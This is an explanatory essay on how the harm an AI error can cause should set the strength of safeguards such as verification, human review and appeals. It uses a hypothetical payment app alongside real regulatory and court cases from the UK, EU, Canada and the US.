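# How the consequence of an AI error should set the strength of safeguards

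## Features that assist, features that block and features that decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) features in consumer products do everything from suggesting a word in a message to refusing a loan, and all of them make errors. A safeguard is any arrangement for catching or correcting an error, such as a check against other evidence, a review by an employee, or a way for the customer to object. Safeguards take money and time, so a company has to choose where to put the strong ones, and the error rate alone is a poor guide. A model that only makes suggestions can be useful even if it is wrong one time in three, while one that freezes bank accounts can cause a customer weeks of hardship even if it is wrong only one time in a thousand.

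Assistive, blocking and deciding features differ in how their output takes effect. An assistive feature produces something that takes effect only if the user accepts it, such as a suggested label or a draft. A blocking feature stops something a person is trying to do, such as make a payment, or takes away something they already have, such as access to an account. A deciding feature determines what a person gets, such as a refund, a loan or a benefit.

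UK data protection law makes a similar distinction, applying stricter rules to automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. An automatic video recommendation usually has no such effect, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Freezing a bank account over possible fraud can have such an effect, because it affects the person's finances and may cause other problems.

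A feature should be called "assistive" only if the user who can refuse its output is also the person affected by the result. Software that gives a refund clerk a fraud score assists the clerk, but the customer has no chance to refuse the score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes such tools in the directive's scope when they give an officer a score, summary or recommendation about a client, even if the officer makes the final decision. Separate legal tests address how much control the officer really has.

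### One payment app and one error

A hypothetical payment app has four AI features. One assists users by suggesting labels for their expenses. Two block activity, one by stopping suspicious payments and the other by locking accounts that a thief seems to have hijacked. The fourth decides refund claims.

A self-employed joiner uses the app on a phone she bought that morning to pay £600 to a timber merchant she has never dealt with. The payment is genuine, but each of the app's features could make an error. One could label the timber "household" instead of "materials". Another could hold the payment as suspected fraud. A third could treat the new phone as a sign of hijacking and lock the account. If the timber never arrives and she claims her money back, a fourth could reject the claim as false.

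| Feature | Who notices the error | Who bears the cost | How soon it can end | What she can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense label | The joiner, on seeing the label | The joiner: a few seconds | At once, by her own hand | Everything |
| Payment block | The joiner, or the merchant who is waiting | Both of them | Minutes to a day, once she confirms the payment | Use the rest of the account |
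| Account lock | The joiner, when the app shuts her out | The joiner and everyone she was due to pay | Hours to weeks, when the company acts | Nothing inside the app |
| Refund decision | The joiner, if the company tells her | The joiner: £600 | Weeks or months, if she challenges it | Use the account, without the £600 |

Features that suggest labels are wrong quite often in real products, but the errors matter little because the user can correct them. Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2025), in *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks*, tested a new model for the bookkeeping program on 15,000 transactions from 7,500 companies. The model's top suggestion matched the company's own label 68.67% of the time, and the right label was among its first five suggestions 88.04% of the time. When the right label was one the company had not used before, the top suggestion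 was correct in only about a fifth of cases. QuickBooks users name their own categories, and two businesses may file the same purchase differently, so the right label is largely whatever the user says it is. The user sees the suggestion, knows what she bought and can change the label, so she can check it better than a reviewer at the software company could.

A lock removes that check, and a hold on a single payment can become a lock. *DRN-6048841*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, concerns a Kroo Bank customer's regular payment to another account in his own name, which the bank's security system flagged. Kroo restricted the whole account from 3.20am until 5.07pm on 1 October 2025, and lifted the restriction once he confirmed the payment. Other payments due that day also failed, and he had to make eleven by hand.

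He could at least end the lock by answering a question, unlike the New Zealand customer described in the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026). In August 2025 her bank's fraud detection flagged a $2,000 cryptocurrency purchase. She confirmed the purchase by phone and staff told her that her access would return, but the bank locked her out again later that day. She asked why, and how to reach her money, but heard nothing until five days later, after she had lodged a complaint. She said she could not pay for essentials in the meantime. The bank eventually paid her $500.

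The bank was worried that a fraudster might be deceiving the customer, and a deceived customer will confirm a payment as readily as a well-informed one. So will a hijacker with her phone. The app therefore cannot simply take the customer's word that a lock is mistaken, and the lock may also close the screen where she would confirm the payment.

Locks can also last much longer. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) reports that a homebuyer in Oxfordshire faced a possible delay to his purchase when the digital bank Revolut suspended his wife's account for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review". The account gave access to a £37,000 deposit. The harm would be the same whether software or staff had ordered the suspension.

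Refund decisions went wrong on a far larger scale at Bank of America, which paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 US states during the COVID-19 pandemic. US law gave the bank ten business days to investigate a payment that a cardholder reported as unauthorised, or generally 45 calendar days if it credited her with the disputed sum in the meantime. Until September 2020, the bank's checks could include comparing where the transaction took place with where the cardholder lived, looking at cash-machine footage or contacting the cardholder. The bank then introduced an automated filter that rejected any claim meeting one or more of three indicators, without further investigation. For most of the following months, it also froze the card accounts of people whose claims the filter rejected.

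The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, counted about 188,000 claims that Bank of America had wrongly rejected in this way by June 2021 (*In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.*, 2022). People with frozen accounts went weeks, or in some cases months, without their benefits. Some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings, and two regulators fined it a total of $225 million (CFPB, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*). The filter was a simple set of flags, far cruder than a modern AI model, but a cardholder wrongly refused by a more accurate model would be in the same position.

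### Wrongful actions and missed cases

The joiner's held payment, locked account and rejected claim are all wrongful actions, or false positives, in which the system acted against someone it should have left alone. The opposite error is a missed case, or false negative, in which the system should have acted and did not. For example, the app lets a thief's payment through, leaves a hijacked account open or pays a dishonest claim.

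Reducing one error usually increases the other. A fraud model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and the company picks a threshold above which the app acts. No threshold perfectly separates fraudulent payments from genuine ones, because honest people sometimes pay strangers at midnight from a new phone, and careful thieves make payments that look ordinary. Suppose the app handles 100,000 payments in a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. A low threshold might stop 90 of the frauds along with 900 genuine payments. A higher threshold might stop only 60 frauds and 200 genuine payments. The app would then stop 700 fewer genuine payments but let through 30 more frauds. A better model or new evidence about the payment can reduce both errors.

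The ombudsman in the Kroo case described the same trade-off in commercial terms. Wrongly flagged payments cause friction and annoy customers, while missed ones may leave the bank to refund the loss, and the bank can decide how much risk to take. The ombudsman rejected the complaint on that reasoning. But although the bank bears the loss when it refunds a theft, the customer bears most of the harm from a wrongful action. Kroo paid £40 in goodwill and lost some loyalty from the customer, who opened an account with another provider. A company that sets its threshold by its own losses alone will probably block too much. The Financial Ombudsman Service does consider the customer's side. According to its *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*, when it investigates it asks firms, among other things, whether the block was likely to cause financial harm.

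### Four safeguards and their price

Companies have four main ways of dealing with these errors.

- **Verification** means checking an AI output against independent evidence before it takes effect; it can stop an error before anyone suffers, but only if such evidence exists and arrives in time.
- **An audit log** holds a record of each decision, from which someone can later reconstruct and challenge it; it can lead the company to other people with the same problem, but it repairs nothing by itself.
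- **Human review** puts the case before a person who is able and authorised to change the outcome before it takes effect; it can catch what the model's data left out, but not if the reviewer lacks the time or the information to disagree.
- **An appeal** lets the affected person challenge the decision afterwards; it can return the money, but not the missed rent day, and it does nothing for people who never ask.

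Bank of America's conduct shows how much the limit on appeals can matter. The bank applied its filter retroactively to claims it had already investigated and paid, and took back the money on more than 11,000 of them. The CFPB found that, until at least December 2021, the bank corrected those reversals only when a cardholder asked it to reconsider.

Giving every feature the strongest version of all four safeguards would take too much work. QuickBooks takes in about 6.2 billion transactions a year. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each label, the work would take some 17 million hours, or more than 9,000 people working full time, to correct errors that users can fix themselves. The safeguards would also make some features too slow to use. A card is useless at a shop till if each payment takes ten minutes to check, though the same delay hardly matters to a refund claim.

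Reviewers also run out of attention. Of the 100,000 payments in the example above, 99,900 are genuine, so a reviewer who examined them all would approve 999 in every 1,000. Approving them unread would give almost the same results. The ICO says human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and it is hard to see how anyone could meet that standard through a day of such work.

An institution may also drop a safeguard that is overloaded. In an internal presentation in September 2020, Bank of America acknowledged that finding fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which was "unmanageable" at that volume. The bank stopped individually investigating the claims that its filter flagged, although those claimants were about to lose access to their money. Its scarce reviewers would have done the most good on those claims.

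### When a suggestion does serious harm

For these reasons, assistive features are usually safe, but users can only catch errors they recognise.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. A chatbot there wrongly stated that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, but Moffatt relied on the answer, bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund within days. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that the correct information was on its website, and even that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people.

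In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and no duty to check one against the other. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, fifteen months after the conversation. Moffatt was free to ignore the chatbot's advice but had no way to tell that it was bad. That problem does not depend on what kind of software the chatbot was, which Air Canada never disclosed.

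Suggestions can also do damage by reaching many people. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, reach more than two billion users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims in them and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0%. In a different test, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found 91% of the answers correct with Google's Gemini 3 model, up from 85% with Gemini 2. At Google's volume, the remaining 9% amounts to millions of wrong answers an hour, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The answers also became harder to check, as the linked sources failed to confirm 56% of the correct answers with Gemini 3, compared with 37% with Gemini 2. Google says Oumi's study has "serious holes".

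Some of the people harmed by a suggestion never see it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the cited sources made those connections. Google replied that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court did not accept this, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), a technology consultant's commentary on the ruling. Even a careful reader's check would have done little to help the publishers, who were not shown the summaries and so could not reject them.

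The payment app's labels carry a smaller version of these risks. In QuickBooks, each label sits under a broader heading that corresponds to the US tax code. The joiner knows she bought timber, but she may not know whether a phone she uses partly for work counts as a business expense. If the app suggests it does, she will probably agree. If the app makes the same mistake for a hundred thousand other traders, most of them will agree too, and the tax authority may be the first to notice. The company has to check a sample of these labels against the tax rules itself, because its users cannot.

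## Testing whether a feature assists or decides in practice

Suppose the payment app's refund model recommends paying or refusing each claim instead of rejecting claims by itself. An employee clicks to confirm, and the company now calls the feature "decision support". The change matters to the joiner who wants her £600 back only if the employee does something before clicking that could change the answer. The company can find out by answering four questions about what happens to real claims.

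1. What happens if nobody intervenes? If the output takes effect anyway, for instance when a timer runs out, the feature blocks or decides, even if someone had the chance to stop it.
2. Who can change the result before it takes effect? That person needs the authority to do so, and must be able to use it without unusual effort or fear of a reprimand.
3. How often do they change it? A figure near zero does not prove that the AI decides, but the company has to be able to explain it.
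4. What do they see besides the AI's output? An employee who sees only a score has no grounds for disagreeing with it.

The company should answer separately for each outcome, since employees may read closely before paying out money and barely look before refusing.

Suppose the model recommends refusing 2,000 claims in one month. Each claim waits until an employee acts on it, so the feature looks assistive. To pay a claim against the model's advice, an employee has to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Employees do this 20 times and accept the other 1,980 recommendations, or 99%. Their screen shows a fraud score and a two-line summary written by the model. Attachments, such as the joiner's messages to the timber merchant, are one click away, and employees open them in only 60 of the 2,000 cases. The feature therefore decides refusals, whatever the company calls it. The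 unopened attachments are better evidence of this than the 99% acceptance rate, because employees who checked every claim carefully could also accept 99% of an excellent model's recommendations.

The same questions help identify assistive features that have started to decide. If the app copies each label into the joiner's tax return unless she corrects it, a label takes effect even if she never saw it.

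### Meaningful human involvement

The stricter UK rules for significant automated decisions apply only if a decision is solely automated, meaning that there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects the person involved to review the case while the outcome can still be changed, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The refund employees have some authority, but they didn't open the claimant's evidence in 1,940 cases, so they can hardly have taken it into account.

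The ICO wants the reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. If an employee examines one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen claimants have had an automated decision. Spot checks are still a good way to estimate how often the model is wrong.

A person also has to be involved before the company applies the decision, while they can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a person look at a case only if the customer challenges it, and it counts those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, an employee who looks at the joiner's locked account the next morning may fix the problem, but the joiner has already spent a night without her money. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either, because neither gives anyone a say in the particular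 case.

The ICO excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's refusal of cards it does not take. A company choosing safeguards should not rely on that exclusion, because Bank of America's fraud filter also applied simple rules and still caused serious harm.

The guidance, dated 31 March 2026, is still a draft. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

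### Employers who thought they were deciding

Companies can misjudge their own processes in good faith. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its March 2026 report on automated recruitment, describes employers who used software to give job applicants a "fit" score. Hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand, so most of the employers believed the software only supported their decisions. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

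In the ICO's case study, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager their answers to its questions. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The manager may still have carefully read the application of a successful candidate for the same job.

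The evidence comes from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). The group is too small and self-selected to give a rate for the whole economy, although employers with something to hide were unlikely to volunteer. The ICO examined processes, not outcomes, so nobody knows how many of the red candidates deserved an interview. Some employers do not claim to have a person involved. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

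### When another company's score is the decision

One company may also run the model while another employs the person who clicks, and each can say that the other decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

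The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if the score plays "a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. It relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank were treated as making the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic behind OQ's score to her, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have the information.

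The payment app could be on either side of this arrangement. If it buys fraud scores from a supplier and refuses nearly every claim above a certain score, the supplier may be making the decision in the legal sense, even though it never deals with the joiner.

The CJEU left national courts to work out when a score plays a determining role, and German courts have disagreed about how to prove it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews rulings from 2024 and 2025. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive, given SCHUFA's place in the credit market, unless SCHUFA proved otherwise. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich rejected that presumption and required specific evidence that the score had decided the outcome in the claimant's own case. SCHUFA planned to appeal the Bayreuth ruling, so courts may settle on requiring specific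 evidence. Bayreuth's approach is more sensible for a company examining its own product, because the company has records of what its employees opened and changed, which a refused customer lacks.

### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Systems built for those uses will have to meet extra requirements from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Annex III does not list ordinary refund claims, and its entry on credit scoring excludes the detection of financial fraud. The Act is still useful here because Article 6(3) exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision and describes what such systems look like.

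A system on the list is not classified as high-risk if it performs any one of four kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

| Exempt task | Example that could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring applications, or marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
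| Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit assessments for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending what to do with that claim |

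The last row would rule out most features that companies describe as "only a recommendation". In the Commission's view, an output can count as preparation if it gives the human assessor general information, but not if it gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, because that plays "a decisive role".

The Commission's approach is stricter than the ICO's. The ICO accepts that a recruiter who weighs a tool's ranking against each candidate's answers and CV is meaningfully involved, whereas the Commission would keep the ranking tool in the high-risk class however diligent the recruiter was. The ICO looks at how someone made a particular decision, while the AI Act applies to a product before its maker knows who will use it or how carefully.

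No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, economic situation or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions. The software might be exempt because it detects patterns, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk. A model that estimates how likely a particular customer is to lie would also be ineligible for an exemption if its use were on the high-risk list.

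Adding human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on the system's purpose. A manager's approval does not change the purpose of a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were enough for an exemption, a company could escape all the requirements by meeting one. The planned human role matters only as evidence of the AI's own task, for instance that this task is limited to preparation. Splitting a system into harmless-looking modules does not exempt it either, because the Commission assesses modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them.

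Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise providers who misclassify a system to avoid the rules. The draft guidelines are not binding and may change. Consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

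### Whether 99% agreement shows that the model is accurate

The payment company might object that its employees accept 99% of the recommended refusals because 99% of them are right. The acceptance rate cannot refute this. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* the share of the wrong ones that employees catch. If employees never depart from a correct recommendation, then:

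acceptance rate = 1 − (*w* × *c*)

A rate of 99% therefore means only that *w* × *c* is 0.01. The company's monthly report would look the same in two different cases. If 1% of the 2,000 recommendations are wrong and employees catch every one, they correct 20 refusals and no honest claimant loses out. If 15% are wrong and employees catch one in fifteen of those, they still correct 20 refusals, but 280 honest claimants lose their money.

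The most direct way to tell these situations apart is to have experienced employees decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendation. In a sample of 400 recommended refusals, they should disagree with the model about 4 times if the model is right 99% of the time, and about 60 times if it is right 85% of the time. Some disagreements will be the employees' mistakes, and in some agreements both will be wrong, so the company should check some cases of each kind against outside evidence, such as the merchant's delivery records.

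It can also measure *c* by planting test claims with deliberately wrong recommendations, as long as no real customer's money depends on them. If employees catch 5 out of 100, their agreement on real claims is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

The company's existing records may show whether employees are judging claims for themselves. If the fraud scores are reliable, about 60% of claims with a score of 0.6 are false. Careful employees with good evidence would then pay roughly 40% of the claims that the model recommends refusing at that score, and very few of those at 0.99. If they accept 99% of the recommendations at both scores, they are probably approving whatever the model recommends. Short reading times suggest the same thing, but reading time is weaker evidence because some false claims are obvious at a glance and an employee can leave a file open without reading it.

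A model that is right 99% of the time still decides the claims if employees do not read them, although its accuracy means it harms fewer people. The CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA depended on how heavily banks relied on the score, not on its accuracy. By the ICO's criteria, an employee who reads every file and could easily change the result is meaningfully involved, even if they agree with the model 99 times in 100. High agreement is a reason to investigate, and the company should assume that the model decides until it has evidence that employees examine the claims.

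### How an assistive feature drifts into deciding

A feature can go from assisting to deciding without any change to its software. At launch, the refund employees might spend six minutes on each claim and override one recommendation in ten. Then the number of claims doubles while the team stays the same size, and managers set a target for claims closed per hour. A year later, employees spend 25 seconds on a claim and override one recommendation in a hundred. Nobody can read a claimant's messages, check them against the merchant's account and reach a view in 25 seconds, so the feature is now deciding claims, even if the model has also improved.

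The ICO found signs of this pressure in recruitment, where employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications. Many suppliers had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions, but their customers used them that way. The European Commission notes that under the AI Act, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk may take on the legal obligations of a provider.

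The payment company should therefore repeat the blind sample whenever claim volumes, staffing, the model or the employees' screen changes substantially. If it finds that employees have stopped reading the claims, it can give them enough time to read them, or it can treat the refusals as automated and protect claimants accordingly.

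## Rating how much harm an error does and whether it can be undone

The joiner can correct a wrong expense label in seconds, but a wrongly locked account could stop her paying her rent. A company that knows which of its features block or decide still has to rank them, because an account locked for three weeks calls for more protection than a payment held for ten minutes. It can rank them by giving each error a consequence level, which rates how much harm the error does, how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The level leaves out how often the error happens, because losing a home does a customer just as much harm when the error that caused it is very rare. The company takes frequency into account when it chooses a threshold.

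### Seven questions about one error

Seven questions cover most of the difference between a mild error and a serious one. Here are the answers for two errors that could affect the joiner.

| Question | Payment held for a day | Account locked for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | The timber arrives a day late | She cannot buy food, fuel or materials from the account |
| How long does it last? | Until she confirms the payment | Until an employee reopens the account |
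| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, almost completely | The company can restore access, but not a job she lost meanwhile |
| How many people does it affect? | Her and the merchant | Her and everyone she was due to pay |
| Is she especially vulnerable? | This matters little unless the payment is urgent | This matters a great deal if she is ill or has no savings |
| What other losses follow? | Perhaps a late start on one job | Missed rent, failed direct debits and late fees |
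| What else can she do? | Use another card, or the rest of her balance | Nothing, if all her money is in the app |

Returning the money does not always undo the harm. If the app refuses the joiner's refund and pays her £600 three months later, she may already have borrowed at high interest or turned down work because she could not buy materials. She also gets the money only if she appeals, and many people won't, so a company should rate a refusal as if the customer never challenges it.

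The number of people affected can exaggerate how serious an error is. If 100,000 customers each spend five seconds correcting a label, they lose almost 140 hours in total, but nobody suffers any significant harm. Adding up such small harms could make a labelling feature look worse than one that occasionally leaves a family without money. The number does matter when it makes each person's harm worse. If a faulty update locks 20,000 accounts in one morning and employees can reopen 2,000 a day, the last customers will wait ten days for a correction that would normally take an hour.

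The company should rate missed cases too. If the app leaves a hijacked account open, a thief may empty it, and the joiner may wait weeks for her money or never get it back. When both errors are this serious, the company has good reason to keep locking suspicious accounts and to end wrongful locks quickly.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the app wrongly locks 1,000 customers' accounts in a year. Of those customers, 950 have another account and lose about £10 worth of time. Another 45 lose about £200 each in charges and missed work. The remaining five lose £5,000 each because a tenancy or a house purchase falls through. The total loss is £43,500, an average of £43.50 per customer.

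No customer in this example loses anything close to the £43.50 average. A goodwill payment of that size, about what Kroo Bank paid its customer, would more than compensate the 950 but cover almost none of the losses of the five. The average is the right figure for estimating the total cost of wrongful locks or comparing two thresholds. But the company should base the consequence level on the worst plausible case, because its safeguards have to work for the people in that case.

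The word "plausible" keeps every feature from ending up at the top of the scale. A wrong expense label could in theory lead to a prosecution for tax fraud, but only after a long run of further mistakes. A wrongful lock can make someone lose a home in ordinary circumstances, if she keeps her money in one account and has a large payment due that week. Real cases help to settle what is plausible, and the Oxfordshire homebuyer whose deposit sat in a suspended Revolut account came close to this outcome. The number of customers also matters, since even an outcome that affects only one locked customer in 200 happens five times a year with the app in this example.

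### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's federal government turns questions like these into a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate decisions about the public. Its open licence lets anyone reuse it, so a company could adapt it to its own products.

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points. A department adds up its points to get a raw impact score, and that score as a percentage of 169 determines which of four levels applies. The government's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes each level in words, including how long a decision's effects usually last. The table uses the directive's wording from before the June 2025 amendments, which are recorded in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The last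 column applies the descriptions to the worst plausible error by each feature of the payment app.

| Level | Score | Impact | Usual effects | In the payment app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Expense label |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Payment hold |
| III | 51–75% | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Account lock, refund refusal |
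| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | None |

Some features do not fit into one row. Holding a payment for timber belongs at Level II, but holding a house deposit on the day of completion could do the same damage as a lock. The company can either rate all holds at Level III or treat large, urgent payments as a separate feature with its own level. The second option is usually better because it reserves the strong safeguards for the payments that need them.

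Canada's score also gives too little weight to impact, a weakness that the verbal descriptions do not share. Only 52 of the 169 points come from the 20 questions about impact, which include the duration and reversibility of the decision. Questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information, are worth 55 points. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A system with the maximum score for impact and for type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at Level II however harmful its errors were.

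A real system that harmful would probably score points on other questions too, but adding up the answers has the same drawback as averaging the losses, because low scores elsewhere can hide one very bad answer. A company that borrows the method should compare the score with the verbal description and use whichever gives the higher level. If the account lock scores 40% but its effects are "difficult to reverse", it belongs at Level III.

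### Whether safeguards should lower the rating

The Canadian questionnaire also has 41 questions about mitigation, meaning the measures a department takes to reduce the risks. They are worth up to 77 points and cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score.

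Suppose a system has a raw score of 95 out of 169, or 56%, which puts it at Level III. If its mitigation score is 62 out of 77, just over the 80% mark, the deduction lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level II. With one fewer mitigation point, it would get no deduction and stay at Level III. Any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in this way.

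Not every system gets the deduction. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an older version of the questionnaire, gave a workload tool for employment insurance a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The tool's final score was also 30, which put it at Level I.

The deduction is circular because safeguards can lower the level, and the level determines which safeguards the department must have. In the directive's text before the 2025 amendments, a person had to make the final decision at Level III, but a system at Level II could decide alone. A department could therefore earn the deduction by planning an audit trail, a privacy assessment and an appeals process, and avoid the requirement for a human decision, even though none of those measures makes a wrong decision less harmful on the day it takes effect.

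The deduction has some merit. It gives departments a reason to think about safeguards early, and they cannot earn it with one or two token measures. It is also too small to lower a system by more than one level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly recognises the circularity, since carrying out the safeguards that a level prescribes does not change that level. Only a new assessment can change it, but that assessment would include the same mitigation questions.

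A measure should lower the harm rating only if it reduces the harm itself, not just the chance that it happens. If an app holds one suspicious payment instead of locking the whole account, a mistake does less damage, so a lower rating is justified. A lower rating is also justified if customers with locked accounts can always withdraw enough for a week's food and rent. Better training data reduces the number of wrongful locks, but not the harm to a customer whose account is wrongly locked. An appeal can shorten the harm, but only for people who use it and only if the company answers promptly.

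The company should rate an error without counting the safeguards that the rating will require. It can then estimate separately how much risk remains with those safeguards. If it combines the two, good safeguards lower the rating, the lower rating makes them optional, and a manager looking for savings can remove them without anyone reassessing the harm.

### What to do about unknown answers

Under the Canadian tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to the risk questions. A department that has never investigated how long a wrong decision lasts would get the same score as one that has established that it lasts a few minutes.

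The instruction is easier to defend at the start of a project, when many answers do not exist yet. Departments complete the assessment at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes live, so they have a chance to fill the gaps. But the instruction also applies to the second assessment, and a team under pressure to launch has little reason to look for answers that would raise its score.

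A safer method would be to calculate the score twice, first giving each unknown risk question its lowest value and then its highest. Suppose the payment company's known answers add up to 80 points, and it does not know how many customers keep all their money in the app. If the unanswered questions are worth up to 14 more points, the score lies between 47% and 56%. The company should treat the feature as Level III until it finds out. A survey of a few hundred customers might be enough, and the higher rating gives the company a reason to pay for one.

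### The test of a "legal or similarly significant effect"

UK and EU data protection law use a single threshold instead of four levels. Under UK law, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or a "similarly significant effect". The ICO describes a legal effect as one that affects a person's legal status or rights, such as a refused visa, a tax bill or a fine. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

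Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, from which the UK rules descend, uses almost the same words and was the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case. EU law forbids solely automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Since reforms in 2025, however, UK law has allowed most of them as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

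A decision can be fully automated without being significant. The ICO contrasts video recommendations with a frozen bank account. Software may make both decisions with nobody involved, but the recommendations typically matter too little to count as significant.

How serious an effect is can depend on who is affected. The ICO describes an online game that profiles children as they play and offers each child personalised advantages to keep them playing. A child is technically free to decline the offer, just as a viewer can ignore a recommended film, but the ICO considers the effect likely to be significant because the game exploits the children's behaviour, for instance by making them feel they will miss out.

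Similar decisions can also affect some people seriously and others hardly at all. The ICO advises organisations to protect everyone unless they are confident they can accurately identify who will be significantly affected. The payment company could not do this for its 1,000 wrongly locked customers. It can see their balances in the app, but not whether they have savings elsewhere or rent due on Friday. To protect the 50 who suffer serious losses, it has to give all 1,000 the same safeguards, even though this will seem wasteful for the other 950. The alternative is to guess which customers are desperate, using the same kind of incomplete data that led to the wrongful locks.

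The legal test cannot replace a consequence level, because it puts every decision above its threshold into one class. A freeze that lasts a weekend and one that causes a family to lose its home could both count as significant, but the second warrants more effort to prevent.

### The EU's exception for fraud detection

Because the EU AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, its high-risk list can leave out harmful ones. The credit-scoring entry, for example, has an exception for fraud detection. A model that refuses the joiner a small overdraft because of her credit score would be high-risk, while a fraud model that locks her whole account for three weeks would not. Yet in its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among the essential private services relevant to that entry.

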